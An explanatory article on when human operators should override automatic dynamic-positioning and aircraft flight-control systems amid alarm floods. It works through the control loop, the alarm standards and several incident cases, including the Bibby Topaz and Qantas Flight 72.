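# Human override of automatic and learned control systems under alarm overload

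## How an automatic controller, its alarms and its operator share control

An automatic control system holds a physical quantity near a value that people have chosen, such as a ship's position over an oil well, the temperature of a chemical reactor or the altitude of an aircraft. A human operator supervises the system and can take control back. When something goes wrong, the operator must decide whether to do so, usually while alarms are sounding. Either choice can be wrong. For example, waiting may let a controller that is working from a false reading push the ship away from the well, but taking over may switch off the only thing still holding the ship in place.

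An override is any human act that replaces, disables or redirects the automatic controller, wholly or in part. Ships with dynamic positioning (DP) are a good place to study overrides because the controller has one plain task and everyone can agree afterwards on whether it failed. DP automatically controls a vessel's thrusters to hold its position and heading without anchors. The technique dates from the 1960s, and according to the US Coast Guard's *Introduction to Dynamic Positioning (DP) Systems* (2019), it is now the main way vessels hold position on the US outer continental shelf for drilling, diving, underwater construction and the transfer of fuel and people between vessels.

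### The loop that holds a ship in place

A floating ship can move in six ways, and DP controls three of them: surge (forward and back), sway (side to side) and yaw (turning). It does not control roll, pitch or heave, but it measures them because they disturb the position readings.

The loop begins with sensors. Gyrocompasses measure the vessel's heading, and wind sensors measure the wind. Position references locate the vessel. Satellite receivers give its position on the globe, acoustic systems measure its position from an underwater beacon, and laser and microwave units measure it from a target, often on a neighbouring platform. Vessels use different kinds of reference because a fault that affects one kind often leaves another working. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, recommends in its *Guidelines for Vessels and Units with Dynamic Positioning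 (DP) Systems* (2017) that the more demanding classes of vessel have at least three independent references, and it does not accept three of the same type.

The computer does not steer by the raw readings. It carries a mathematical model of the ship, with its mass, its resistance to the water, the thrust it is using and the force of the measured wind. From these the model predicts where the ship should be a moment from now. When the next reading arrives, the computer moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

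new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when the reading is more reliable than the prediction. The Kalman filter, the usual method for choosing K, weights the reading and the prediction by their expected errors. The model's "current" term includes any steady force that the rest of the model does not account for, so the current shown on a DP screen partly reflects the model's errors.

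The computer also uses this subtraction to test the references. If the gap between reading and prediction exceeds some multiple of the expected spread, the computer rejects the reading and raises a warning. Suppose the expected spread is 1 metre and the limit is three times that. If a satellite receiver's reading jumps 8 metres, it fails at once. If the reading drifts by 5 centimetres a second, it may pass every check, because each accepted reading shifts the prediction towards it. The controller then keeps the *estimated* position on target while the ship moves away, and the screen shows the ship on target. Two receivers that share an error are worse, because they can shift the estimate so far that the test rejects the accurate reference.

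The controller proper turns the estimate into a demand for force. In its simplest form:

force = −(P × offset) − (D × speed) − wind force − current force

The offset is the distance from the wanted position, and engineers choose P and D so that the ship returns quickly without overshooting. The controller calculates a force along the ship, a force across it and a turning moment. A final step, thrust allocation, divides these among the thrusters. Six thrusters that can each vary in strength and direction can produce the same forces and moment in many ways, so the computer looks for a combination that stays within every thruster's limits and uses little power. If a thruster stops, the computer recalculates using the other five. The whole cycle repeats with new sensor measurements as the ship moves.

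The DP operator works outside this loop. According to the US Coast Guard, the operator is a trained navigational officer who enters the desired position and heading, then monitors the weather, power supply, thrusters, control system and the vessel's remaining ability to hold position.

### Losing position, and the single-fault rule

A ship on DP can lose position in two main ways. In a drive-off, the thrusters push the vessel away from its target. Olubitan, Loughney and colleagues (2018), in *An investigation and statistical analysis into the incidents and failures*, trace this usually to a control system that holds a wrong value for the ship's position. In a drift-off there is too little thrust to resist wind, waves and current, as after a blackout. (A third label, large excursion, covers a ship that strays beyond its normal range of movement. It grew out of arguments over how to count vessels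 that recovered quickly.)

The difference between a drive-off and a drift-off matters a great deal to an operator about to intervene, because stopping the thrusters can end a drive-off, but during a drift-off it removes what little thrust is holding the ship.

Operators can have very little time to act. *Risk Analysis of DP Incidents during Drilling Operations* (Sanchez-Varela, Boullosa-Falces and colleagues, 2021) describes the "watch circles" that drilling crews use around a well. A ship that passes the yellow circle prepares to disconnect from the well, and one that passes the red circle disconnects. One proposal places the circles where the riser, the pipe between ship and wellhead, leans by 3 and 5 degrees, although crews in deep water or near other structures need to set them case by case. In an invented example with 500 metres of water and a straight riser, those angles correspond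 to offsets of about 26 and 44 metres. If 1.8 meganewtons of unopposed thrust push a 60,000-tonne drillship from rest, and water resistance is ignored, the ship accelerates at 0.03 metres per second squared. It crosses the yellow circle after 42 seconds and the red one 12 seconds later. A real ship would take somewhat longer, but the crew would still not have time to consult a manual.

Designers try to ensure that it never comes to this. IMO sorts DP vessels into three equipment classes by what a single fault can do to them:

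- In class 1, a single fault may cause a loss of position.
- In class 2, no single fault in an active component (a generator, a thruster, a switchboard, a communications network) may do so.
- In class 3, the ship must also survive the failure of any normally static part, such as a pipe or cable, and the loss of every component in one watertight compartment or fire zone to flooding or fire.

The owner and the customer agree on the class a job requires, based on an analysis of the consequences of losing position. Classes 2 and 3 meet the rule through redundancy, with at least two control computers that change over automatically and a power system that splits into separate parts when one part fails.

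Class 2 and 3 vessels run a program that checks whether they still have enough redundancy. The International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA), the trade body that collects DP incident reports, defines the program as a monitoring function in *DP Consequence Analysis* (2022). It raises an alarm if, in the present weather, the worst single failure that the designers planned for would make the ship lose its position or heading. Because that failure is hypothetical, the alarm can sound while the ship is exactly where it should be. The proper response is normally to bring the work to a safe stop and leave the controller running.

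Some ships have not met the single-fault design rule. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated an incident in which both halves of a duplicated data network failed at the same time. HSE's *Warning to offshore industry on blocking of data communications* reports that one fault can stop all communication on such a network.

Under the IMO guidelines for classes 2 and 3, a single inadvertent act counts as a single fault if it is reasonably probable, and no such act at the operator's panel should be able to make the ship lose position. The guidelines thus treat the operator as another part that may fail, but they also provide the operator with stops, levers and a joystick for use when the automatic system fails.

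### Ways of taking over

Those controls allow several degrees of override. From the mildest to the most complete:

- Deselecting a sensor or position reference. The loop keeps running on whatever remains. This cures the creeping satellite receiver described above, provided that the operator removes the faulty reference and keeps the good ones.
- Stopping one thruster. IMO asks for an individual emergency stop for each thruster at the DP control station. Its guidelines also provide that a failing thruster should not increase its thrust or change direction, and the stop is the remedy when one does so anyway. The computer then reallocates the force among the others.
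- Taking some axes by joystick. The operator commands surge and sway by hand while the computer holds the heading. The independent joystick has its own power supply and does not rely on the main DP system.
- Full manual control, with a separate lever for each thruster.

Each of these steps gives the operator more of the control work. With the joystick, the operator replaces the controller, but a computer still divides the thrust among the thrusters. With the levers, the operator also has to divide the thrust, estimating by eye what combination of thrusters will move a large ship sideways without turning it.

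On Class 3 vessels, the operator can instead hand over control to a second automatic system in a separate, fire-protected room. IMO specifies that this switchover should be done manually at the backup computer, so that a failure of the main system cannot block it.

### How one fault becomes an alarm flood

To choose sensibly among these options, the operator needs to know what has gone wrong. The alarms should provide that information, but a single fault in a highly interconnected system can set off so many that the operator cannot tell what went wrong.

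In a hypothetical class 2 vessel, two generators feed each of the port and starboard switchboards, and each board drives three thrusters. A short circuit hits the port board. Both port generators trip (2 alarms) and the board reports low voltage (1). Its three thrusters stop (3), and each reports low oil pressure, low cooling flow and "not ready for DP" (9). A battery unit reports that it has lost its charging supply (1). A cooling pump and a ventilation fan stop (2). The two starboard generators take up the load and report high load (2). The consequence analysis warns that one more failure would make the ship lose position (1). One fault has produced 21 alarms within perhaps half a minute, though the ship has not moved. The design has worked as intended, and the operator's best course is probably to leave the DP controller alone and bring the job to a safe stop, but a scrolling list of 21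 alarms does not make that obvious.

Systems accumulate this many alarms gradually. *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods*, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), describes how engineers add an alarm each time they recognise another possible failure, until the number of alarms in bad conditions becomes another cause of failure. EEMUA's Publication 191 has guided alarm design in process plants since 1999.

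An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can assess them. For each alarm, the operator has to notice the signal, diagnose its cause and location, decide on a response and carry it out, according to Human Reliability's *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response*. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, defines a flood as starting when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The guide also gives the main targets from EEMUA 191 and two closely related standards, ISA-18.2 of the International Society of Automation and IEC 62682 of the International Electrotechnical Commission.

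| Measure | ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 | EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes, steady running | about 1 | about 1 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | 10 in earlier editions; 20 or fewer in the third |
| Stale alarms (active for a day or so) | fewer than 5 | fewer than 10 |
| Low, medium and high priority | about 80%, 15% and 5% | about 80%, 15% and 5% |

ISA and IEC also want a plant to spend less than 1% of its time in flood. Their figures match because the IEC adapted the first edition of its standard from the American one and made only minor technical changes in the second, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). Sources give different figures for the peak rate in the EEMUA row. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011), which drew on the second edition of EEMUA 191, gives a ceiling of 10 alarms in ten minutes. The IChemE Safety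 Centre attributes a figure of 20 to the third edition and itself grades anything from 11 to 20 as sub-optimal. EEMUA (2024) has since published a fourth edition.

The figure of one alarm per ten minutes is based on the assumption that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading return to normal. Many plants far exceed this rate. The Energy Institute gives average rates per ten minutes of 6 alarms in oil and gas, 9 in petrochemicals and 8 in power generation, with peaks of 220, 180 and 350 respectively. The highest peak is equivalent to one alarm every 1.7 seconds. The Institute warns that even at ten alarms a minute, operators in an emergency soon abandon the alarm list and look for another way to solve the problem. These figures are old. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005), a benchmarking study from the same period, suggests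 that the difficulty lies mainly in upsets. Of 37 operator consoles, about a third met the EEMUA target in normal running and about another quarter came close, but the limit for the first ten minutes after a major upset remained hard to meet.

All these limits come from process plants with central control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust them. A ship's bridge, where the yellow circle may be 42 seconds away, could hardly use the ten-minute assumption unchanged. Under the IMO guidelines, a failure in any system connected to the DP system should trigger a visible and audible alarm, and the system should keep a record of these failures. The guidelines don't limit how many alarms may sound at once.

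### Failure signatures, and controllers that may have none

The 21 alarms from the port switchboard fit a pattern. Every thruster that stopped draws power from the same board, every thruster on the other board is still running, and the position references agree with one another. An operator who has seen that combination before can identify the fault without reading most of the list. A failure signature is a known, repeatable pattern of alarms and readings that points to one kind of fault.

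Faults in a conventional system have known signatures because engineers work through them in advance. For classes 2 and 3, IMO calls for a failure modes and effects analysis, which systematically lists how each part can fail and what follows, and for sea trials to confirm it. A crew that has watched a switchboard go dead in a trial knows what that failure looks like. The coverage has gaps, because although Sanchez-Varela and colleagues observe that an alarm usually accompanies a component failure, they also count incidents that began with poor settings, in which every component may have been working as set.

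A learned controller weakens the arrangement further. Engineers wrote the rule in the loop above, and each term in it has a known purpose, such as countering the wind or damping the speed. In a learned controller, a training procedure fits the rule to recorded data or simulated trials. The rule is commonly a neural network, a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that computes thruster commands from the wind and the ship's position, speed and heading. Training might run the network through many simulated storms, score it for staying on target and saving fuel, and adjust the numbers to raise the score. The network may replace the whole controller or a single part such as thrust allocation. It can perform very well in conditions like those it was trained on, but no single number in it represents wind or drag, so an engineer cannot tell from the numbers how it will behave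 in different conditions.

A learned controller's errors may trip no alarm of their own, because most alarms watch components by comparing a voltage, a pressure or a signal with a limit. The controller might meet a combination of swell and current unlike anything in its training (distribution shift) and send out a poor set of commands. The commands are within the normal range, the thrusters carry them out, the position references agree and neither computer shows a fault. A second computer running the same network does not help, since it will produce the same poor commands from the same readings. The first alarm may be the one for leaving position, and it would not identify the cause. Conventional controllers can also go wrong without an alarm, as with the creeping satellite receiver, but an engineer can describe that mechanism beforehand and teach the crew to look for it, whereas a learned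 controller's errors may have no recurring pattern to teach.

There are four main views on who should decide when to override an automatic controller. The first is that operators should keep full authority to take over, because a person can respond to problems that the designers did not foresee. The second is that this authority should be restricted, because people who intervene in a hurry can turn a fault that the system would have survived into an accident. The third is that the alarms should be fixed before anyone decides how much authority operators get, because it means little to trust or mistrust operators who cannot see what is wrong. The fourth is that the decision should belong to a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the controller as it runs and switches to a simpler, better understood backup controller when the check fails.

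## The case for the operator as the last safeguard

People who think operators should keep full authority to take over argue first that operators have information the controller lacks. If a DP computer's sensors or its model of the ship are wrong in a way nobody planned for, the computer has nothing else to check them against. The operator sees the same screen, but can also look out of the window, feel the deck move, telephone the engine room and draw on some years of watching how the ship normally behaves. A person can therefore notice that the ship is leaving its station while the computer's estimate shows it on target, and can act before anyone knows which part has failed.

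People who hold this view claim only that a ship will sooner or later meet a failure for which the automatic system has no response, and that someone on board must then be able to take control at once. They need not believe that operators are usually right.

### Deciding without a diagnosis

In 1986, Gary Klein and colleagues proposed an explanation of how people can choose well in a few seconds, based on a study of officers who command crews at fires. The officers recognised a situation as a familiar type, thought of the action that usually goes with it, imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work, and then took it. They looked for a workable action rather than comparing options to find the best one. Psychologists call this recognition-primed decision making. It depends on having met similar situations before, though what a person recognises may be quite general, such as a ship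 that is moving when its thrusters should be stopping it.

Øvergård, Sorensen and colleagues (2014), in *Characteristics of Dynamic Positioning Operators' Situation Awareness and Decision Making*, looked for this kind of decision on dynamic positioning (DP) vessels. They interviewed 13 operators for about an hour each, using the Critical Decision Method, in which a person retells a real incident and the interviewer asks what they noticed and decided at each point. The operators all had at least three years' experience in the job, and the average was 13 years. Each was asked for two critical incidents, but two operators could recall only one, so there were 24 in total. Bad weather or sea conditions started seven of the incidents, faults in power management or the DP system started six, and human error started six.

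The researchers used the transcripts to build a timeline for each incident and then an event tree, a diagram that branches at each yes-or-no question. The questions were whether the operator had identified the initiating event, realised that there was a problem, and expected the incident. These questions follow a standard three-level account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the relevant facts, understands them, and then projects what will happen next.

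Operators prevented an accident in all 24 incidents, although they identified the initiating event in time in only 10. In the other 14, they learned what had started the trouble after it was over. They realised that something was wrong in 19 incidents and foresaw the incident in 5. In 9 incidents, an operator knew there was a problem without having identified its source, which does not fit a model where understanding has to follow perception.

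The paper's abstract gives 10 incidents in which operators missed the initiating event but realised the problem, while the body gives 9. The body's figures are probably the ones to use, since they add up: 10 identified, 9 missed but realised, and 5 neither.

Operators can rescue a ship without a diagnosis, but it is less clear that they do it by insight. In 18 incidents they followed a set company procedure. One told the interviewer, "That is never questioned. The decision is to withdraw." In three more they found a quicker way within the procedure, and in the last three they knowingly broke it, some because they knew the ship still had enough power to hold position. All six of these incidents had taken the operator by surprise. Recognition of the kind Klein described does appear. One operator was so familiar with his ship that when he saw a thruster's speed change on the screen, he knew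 at once what had failed and what to do. In the most common pattern, though, someone noticed that something was wrong and followed the procedure, usually under manual control.

The 24 out of 24 figure does not measure how often operators succeed, because Øvergård and colleagues accepted only incidents that ended without an accident. "Recovered" means only that the operator averted an accident, and the outcomes in the event tree still include drive-offs, drift-offs and one ship on a collision course.

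### When the computer rejects good readings

IMCA's *There* (2024) describes a class 2 supply vessel handling cargo beside an offshore installation. It was using two satellite receivers, a radar reference and a laser reference. The swell was 3.2 metres and the wind about 28 knots. The ship lay on the lee side, where the weather would carry it clear of the installation if it lost thrust, so the master and operators had tolerated frequent excursions of 3 to 5 metres.

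At 10:08 the ship was about 2 metres and 2 degrees off, and the system gave out-of-limit warnings. Over the next couple of seconds a prediction-error alarm came up for each reference in turn. The operator's screen showed one line of alarms at a time. Someone accepted the alarms as they arrived without opening the full list, so nobody saw the one reporting that the system had no references left. The ship began to drift aft and swing. The operator watched the display and waited for the thrusters to push back, but they did not, although the references still appeared to be online. When the ship gathered speed away from the installation, the operator took surge and sway on the joystick. The alarm for loss of position sounded only then. The operator drove the ship out of the 500-metre zone around the installation.

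Several waves in a row had pushed the ship faster than its model could account for. When the gap between measured and predicted position passed 5 metres, the computer rejected all four references. This test, described earlier, is meant to catch a faulty receiver, but here it rejected correct measurements because the prediction was wrong. Waiting could not help the operator. After a diving vessel lost its references in much the same way, IMCA (2006) had explained that a DP system without references falls back on its model and applies the average thrust that had been holding the ship before. That thrust cannot correct for a movement the system no longer measures.

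The operator knew only that the ship was going the wrong way and the thrusters were not stopping it. That was enough to choose the joystick, which IMCA judged a valid choice. IMCA said the crew could also have recalibrated all the references, or waited 30 seconds for the system to report the dropout and recalibrate by itself. This last option makes the case weaker evidence for the operator as a safeguard, because the controller would have recovered unaided. Waiting may well have been safe with the ship drifting away from the installation, but it might not be if a ship were drifting towards it.

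Wave trains of this kind are a known problem. A report for the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (2021) refers to several cases in which large wave forces, in normal operating conditions, pushed DP-controlled drilling rigs and similar units off position. IMCA's *Force off position*, an account of another such incident, says that an experienced operator should know the recovery procedure and that the procedure differs by manufacturer and by generation of control system. An operator who changes ships may therefore have to learn a new one.

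IMCA's *DP Station Keeping Bulletin 02/20* (2020) describes a plainer error. A class 2 vessel had a cargo hose connected in calm weather when, at 13:30, it received a request to move a short distance. At 13:32 the operator entered two moves of 1 metre to starboard, a few seconds apart, and the vessel suddenly drove off. By 13:33 the DP system was showing its position as zero latitude and zero longitude, a point in the Atlantic off West Africa. At 13:35 the operator took over with the independent joystick. A minute later the readings were back to normal and the vessel was in DP again, and at 13:45 it left the 500-metre zone for an investigation. The manufacturer found that entering two move commands before the screen had refreshed would reset the system to a zero position.

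The offset in the force equation had jumped from a metre or two to many kilometres, enough to make a controller call for all available thrust. Any navigator could recognise that the ship had not travelled to the equator in under a minute, but the controller could not. IMCA credited the operators' training and competence for the response. Still, a few lines of code that rejected any sudden jump of more than, say, a kilometre would also have caught this fault, and sooner than three minutes after the command.

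The same bulletin describes a smaller override on a class 1 vessel that was using DP while moored. Bad data sent the port propeller to full pitch, a mooring line parted, and the ship swung out with a crane still hooked to its cargo. The crew took manual control of sway only, using the joystick, which kept the bow off the installation, and had the ship back in position about a minute later. They may have contributed to the incident, since IMCA found no evidence that anyone had allowed for the pull of the mooring lines when setting up the DP system.

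Operators can also stop a job when the controller is working properly. In IMCA's *Holding position, losing references* (2026), a class 2 vessel was approaching a floating production unit that swings around its mooring with the weather. To work close to it, the vessel needed two references that measured its position relative to the unit, as well as its satellite receivers. A long swell with a period close to the vessel's natural rolling period made it roll by 15 to 20 degrees, and both relative references began to drop out. The crew moved away and the rolling eased, but the same thing happened when they tried again, so they suspended the work until the sea improved.

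The satellite positions stayed healthy throughout, and no controller had failed. The crew contributed the knowledge that cargo work at close quarters needed the relative references, and that the ship could not turn to a better heading because it had to match the unit's. IMCA credits the decision to suspend work with preventing further escalation. The incident is good evidence for letting crews stop work, though it does not bear much on whether they should take manual control of the thrusters.

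### When the automatic system has nothing left

In some failures the automatic system can no longer help, so operators lose little by overriding it. A drilling rig in the 2020 bulletin blacked out and lost all four of its running thrusters after someone doing maintenance accidentally connected an idle generator to a live switchboard. The power management system started standby generators but could not bring thrusters back into DP, so the operators had to start three idle thrusters by hand, and a technical officer had to reset two more. Within three minutes the rig was holding position.

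The best-known case of this kind is the diving support vessel *Bibby Topaz*. On 18 September 2012 it was holding position in the North Sea in 30 knots of wind, with two divers working about 90 metres down in a drilling template, a steel frame on the seabed. *INCIDENT TIMELINE*, written by the vessel's operating company and reposted on a mariners' forum, puts the first DP alarms at 22:10. IMCA's *Serious DP diving incident* (2013), which does not name the ship, traces them to a jam in the data network that links the control computers to the thrusters and sensors. This is the failure behind HSE's warning about duplicated networks. The modules at the thruster end lost contact with the computers and, as designed, set the thrust command to zero. The control system did not detect the jam.

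CADC's *Dynamically Positioned Vessel Run-off / Severance of Bell Diver’s Umbilical* (2012), a notice from a Canadian diving contractors' association, reports that the bridge team first tried to reselect the thrusters in DP and then switched to manual control. At about 22:12 one diver's umbilical, which carried his gas, hot water and communications, snagged on the template and broke. Meanwhile the engineers checked the propulsion and found that the thrusters were sound and the fault was in the DP control system, so the bridge team had reason to persist with the manual levers. By 22:17 the master and chief officer had control of the ship, about 240 metres from the template. The ship was close to the template again at 22:40, and at 22:48 the diver was in the bell, unconscious, but he recovered.

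Accounts differ over what brought the ship back. The company's timeline has the master driving it by hand. Griswold (2019), in *New Documentary Portrays What "Alone" Really Means*, a review of the film *Last Breath*, calls the manual attempts pathetic and says the ship returned only after a technician rebooted the three DP computers. IMCA's account allows for both. In it, the officers gained manual control and headed back, and the crew then cycled the power to the DP system and returned to automatic. Most likely, people stopped the drift and the restarted controller did the fine positioning over the diver. If so, the override gave the crew time to restore the automatic system but did not replace it. Luck also played a large part, since the diver had five minutes of reserve gas, according to Griswold, and had been cut off for about half an hour.

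Crews have the authority to take manual control of such a ship, but doing so is hard and they may be losing the skill. In Ships and Oil's *ship handling*, a former shipmaster recalls hearing at a conference that the *Bibby Topaz* had apparently needed both master and mate at the controls, because one person could not work them all. He adds that some companies forbid manual control within 500 metres of their installations, which is where a crew would need it. In its list of lessons, IMCA says that crews should understand the manual systems better and set aside time to drive the vessel by hand.

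### Qantas Flight 72

Aviation supplies a harder test, because the pilot of a modern airliner cannot always override the computer. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau summarises its investigation of one such case in *In-flight upset* (2011). On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. At 04:40:26 UTC one of its three air data units, which supply figures such as airspeed and altitude, began sending intermittent false values. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected itself and the captain took manual control. Within another five seconds caution messages began, along with brief, mostly false warnings of stall (flying too slowly to stay up) and overspeed (flying faster than the aircraft's limit).

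The captain's display was fluctuating, but the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, and nothing else suggested a stall or excessive speed. The captain was unsure of his own display, so he flew by the others without knowing what had failed. The crew tried the second autopilot and disconnected it after 15 seconds. No message on their screen required urgent action or indicated a problem with the flight controls.

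The nose dropped at 04:42:27. In a fly-by-wire aircraft such as the A330, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to flight control computers that move the control surfaces, so the computers were still moving those surfaces after the autopilot was switched off. They were checking three values of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the first or second value differed from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. Two false spikes 1.2 seconds apart could get past this check, and the computers responded by pushing the nose down.

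The captain immediately pulled back on the sidestick. According to the ATSB's final report, the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds, then responded normally. It lost 690 feet before the descent ended. The upset threw people who weren't strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 119, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder drop followed at 04:45:08. By then messages were scrolling faster than the crew could clear them, and the crew said the constant aural alerts, which they could not silence, were a significant distraction.

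The captain then disconnected the automatic thrust, trimmed the aircraft by hand and flew on the standby instruments for the rest of the flight. The crew feared another drop and knew that people were hurt, so they diverted to Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport. On the way, they consulted the airline's engineers by satellite telephone and switched off one flight control computer at the engineers' suggestion, but the warnings continued. The aircraft landed at 05:32.

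The ATSB called the crew's responses timely and appropriate. The captain compared instruments and set aside the bad data, which is close to what the flight control computers were designed to do and failed to do here. But when the computers pitched the aircraft down, his sidestick had no effect for roughly as long as their command lasted, which was less than two seconds. It is therefore hard to say how far his pull on the stick ended the dive and how far it ended by itself. The investigators also thought it very unlikely that the design fault could have led to anything worse. The captain's clearest contributions were choosing which instruments to rely on and deciding to land early. Airbus fixed the fault permanently by redesigning the algorithm.

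### Are these chosen successes?

Even if every detail above is accurate, the cases may have been chosen because they ended well. The interview study included only cases that did. IMCA's cases come from reports that its members choose to send, and a company may be more willing to report a good save than a mistake. An operator's intervention can also cause an incident. ADCI (2013), a notice from the Association of Diving Contractors International, describes a diving vessel that went adrift after its operator pressed the button that switches station keeping from automatic to manual, whether deliberately or by accident. The vessel's data recorder confirmed this. The ship had gone 46 months on charter without a DP incident, and its crew had already installed the software fix issued after the *Bibby Topaz*.

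Defenders of this view can reply that they do not need a success rate to show that manual control must exist, because one real case where it was needed is enough. On the *Bibby Topaz* the automatic system was commanding zero thrust, and on the drilling rig it could not restart the thrusters. Without manual control, both ships would have kept drifting until someone repaired or restarted the automatic system. The reply seems right as far as it goes. It justifies fitting the levers and training people to use them, especially where the controller has plainly stopped working.

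The case is weaker when the operator is merely uneasy about a controller that still has the ship under control, because a mistaken takeover can create the emergency. To judge that operator's authority, one would need to count the interventions that went wrong as well as the rescues, using incident records or simulator trials, where a failed rescue is as visible as a successful one.

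## The case for limiting operator override

People who want to restrict override start from the single-fault rule. If a part fails on a class 2 or 3 ship and the ship stays where it is, the design has worked. An operator who then switches to manual replaces a controller that is still holding position with one person at a joystick or a row of levers, who may not have used them in months. On this view, the crew should leave the controller on and use it to move the ship somewhere safe.

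A second argument is that the easier it is to press the button that switches DP off, the more often someone will press it by mistake. Nothing is wrong during nearly all of a ship's hours on DP, so there is rarely a good reason to use the button. Both arguments can hold even if operators are competent and ships need manual control.

### Taking over from a ship that is holding position

IMCA's *Switching to manual mode caused loss of position* (2018) describes the clearest case. A class 2 supply vessel was unloading cargo at a fixed platform. The crane on the south-east side was unavailable, so the vessel lay on the north-west side in a "blow on" position, where the weather pushes a ship towards the platform. Its power supplies and thrusters formed two equal groups, which the crew ran separately so that a fault in one could not spread to the other. The port aft thruster failed and tripped out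 of dynamic positioning (DP) control. The vessel held its position because the weather was within limits and the failure was no worse than the designers had planned for.

The vessel had lost its redundancy, and the crew rightly stopped cargo work at once and prepared to leave the 500-metre zone. After consulting the master, the operator decided to leave under manual control. As soon as the operator switched to manual, the vessel began to lose position, and it touched the platform lightly before the crew regained control.

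The investigation found that when an operator deselects automatic control of an axis, the system sets the thruster commands for that axis to zero, so the thrusters that had been holding the ship against the weather stopped pushing. A hypothetical 5,000-tonne vessel that needs 150 kilonewtons of thrust to stay off a platform would, without that thrust, accelerate towards it at 0.03 metres per second squared. Ignoring water resistance, it would cover 10 metres in about 26 seconds. An operator who expects this can push the joystick over immediately, but one who expects the ship to stay put has to notice the movement first, and may then lose more time looking for a second fault.

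IMCA called the operator's decision incorrect and said that the vessel could have moved away without harm under DP. That seems right, since the controller had already managed without the thruster, and a DP system can move a ship slowly by shifting its target. IMCA also found that the vessel's operations manual did not explain what to do after a major failure or how a change of mode would affect the ship's position. That information would have made the right choice obvious to the operator.

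Riviera's *Navigating errors saw vessel twice collide with offshore wind turbine*, a trade-press account of an IMCA report, describes a similar case in a wind farm. A vessel was leaving a turbine in worsening weather when, about 120 metres away, the crew switched from DP to the independent joystick. The thrusters returned to zero pitch, leaving the vessel without drive in 28 knots of wind, and the weather turned it back towards the turbine. The crew regained control but could not stop the vessel from hitting the turbine's working platform twice. Later tests found no technical defect. The master had misjudged how the systems would behave during the changeover.

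Operators may struggle with manual control even after they have had time to adjust to it. IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 01/21* (2021) describes a vessel that touched an installation in light weather after 11 minutes under joystick control. IMCA had too little detail to explain the contact and assumed that the operators lacked the skill.

These cases show that a manual takeover can turn a fault the ship has survived into a collision, even when every remaining part works. They can't be used to estimate how often takeovers go wrong, because a crew that loses a thruster, switches to manual and moves away safely may have little reason to report the switch.

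### Repairs and recalibrations that make things worse

Crews can also undo a successful automatic response without touching the controller. In one incident in IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 04/23* (2023), a vessel was operating an underwater robot beside an oil platform when one of its two port generators tripped. The other took the load and the vessel did not move. The crew recalled the robot and started to leave. Before the vessel was clear of the 500-metre zone, the technical staff, wrongly believing they had found the fault, reconnected the generator. A voltage spike blacked out the whole port switchboard. The vessel's operating guidelines had ruled out restarting failed machinery until the vessel was safe.

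On another vessel in the bulletin, a thruster shut down three times with the same over-voltage alarm. Each time the crew checked the circuit boards, cleared the alarm and tried to restart the thruster. The third attempt ended in a partial blackout, though the ship held position on its two remaining thrusters. A power-switching module in the thruster's drive had failed, and IMCA assumes that the repeated restarts eventually tripped the generator. In both cases the crew used up the safety margin left by the redundant design.

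The same bulletin describes a case where leaving the system alone would not clearly have been better. A diving vessel in 25 metres of water was using two satellite receivers and two acoustic references, all weighted equally. During a series of moves, the acoustic readings began to drift away from the satellite readings and the thrusters worked harder. The operator decided to recalibrate one satellite receiver, which meant deselecting it. But the acoustic references were in error, probably because of reflections and other conditions in the shallow water.

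As an invented example, suppose two of a ship's four position references are acoustic and both have shifted by 6 metres. If the computer takes a simple average, its estimate is wrong by 3 metres. After the operator removes one good reference, the estimate is wrong by 4 metres, and the controller moves the ship to correct an error that does not exist. On the real vessel, the crew then recalibrated every reference over the next 40 minutes, and the ship moved 40 metres off position. Each recalibration gave that reference a new origin, so the crew gradually moved the point that the computer was trying to hold.

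The right response was probably to deselect both acoustic references. The vessel also had two taut-wire systems, which measure position from the angle of a weighted wire to the seabed, and IMCA suggests that one of these might have served better. The case is therefore evidence against changing references before working out which ones are wrong, but it gives little support to a rule that operators should leave the controller alone.

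### Switching DP off by accident

In the cases so far, people acted deliberately. *Some Ergonomic Issues of DP Vessel Controls* (Hadfield, 2018) describes an accidental override on a drilling rig connected to a well. Someone operated the button that transfers control from DP to manual levers, and the crew did not know they had lost DP. The button needed two pushes within two seconds and was on a small panel two desks from the DP operator. Hadfield is an inspector at HSE, which followed the company's investigation of the incident in 2016. The investigators thought that someone working at the panel had leant on the button, taken notes on top of it or covered it with papers.

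The crew noticed at once that the rig was moving, but they thought DP was still engaged and had developed a fault. The main message on the screen was "THRUSTER NOT READY", which could have meant several things. After one minute the bridge alerted the drill floor. At three minutes the rig was 8 metres off location, its red limit, and the crew began an emergency disconnection, which involves cutting the drill pipe at the seabed. They also had to disconnect a supply vessel that was pumping fuel to the rig. The rig was free of the well at five minutes. No one realised that the rig was in manual mode until six minutes, after which the bridge team could control it.

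The crew therefore had full manual control for six minutes but did not use it, because they did not know they had it, so giving them more authority would have made no difference.

In a similar incident that year, a vessel drifted more than 40 metres while divers worked on the seabed, after something, thought to be a notepad, pressed the surge button twice. The vessel's operating company had rated such an event "unlikely". The incident led Australia's offshore safety regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), to search the incident descriptions in IMCA's data for 2000 to 2016 for others. NOPSEMA's *Error tolerance in dynamic positioning systems* (2018) reports fourteen more incidents linked to inadvertent changes of DP mode. In five of them, the cause was a clipboard or notebook put on the console.

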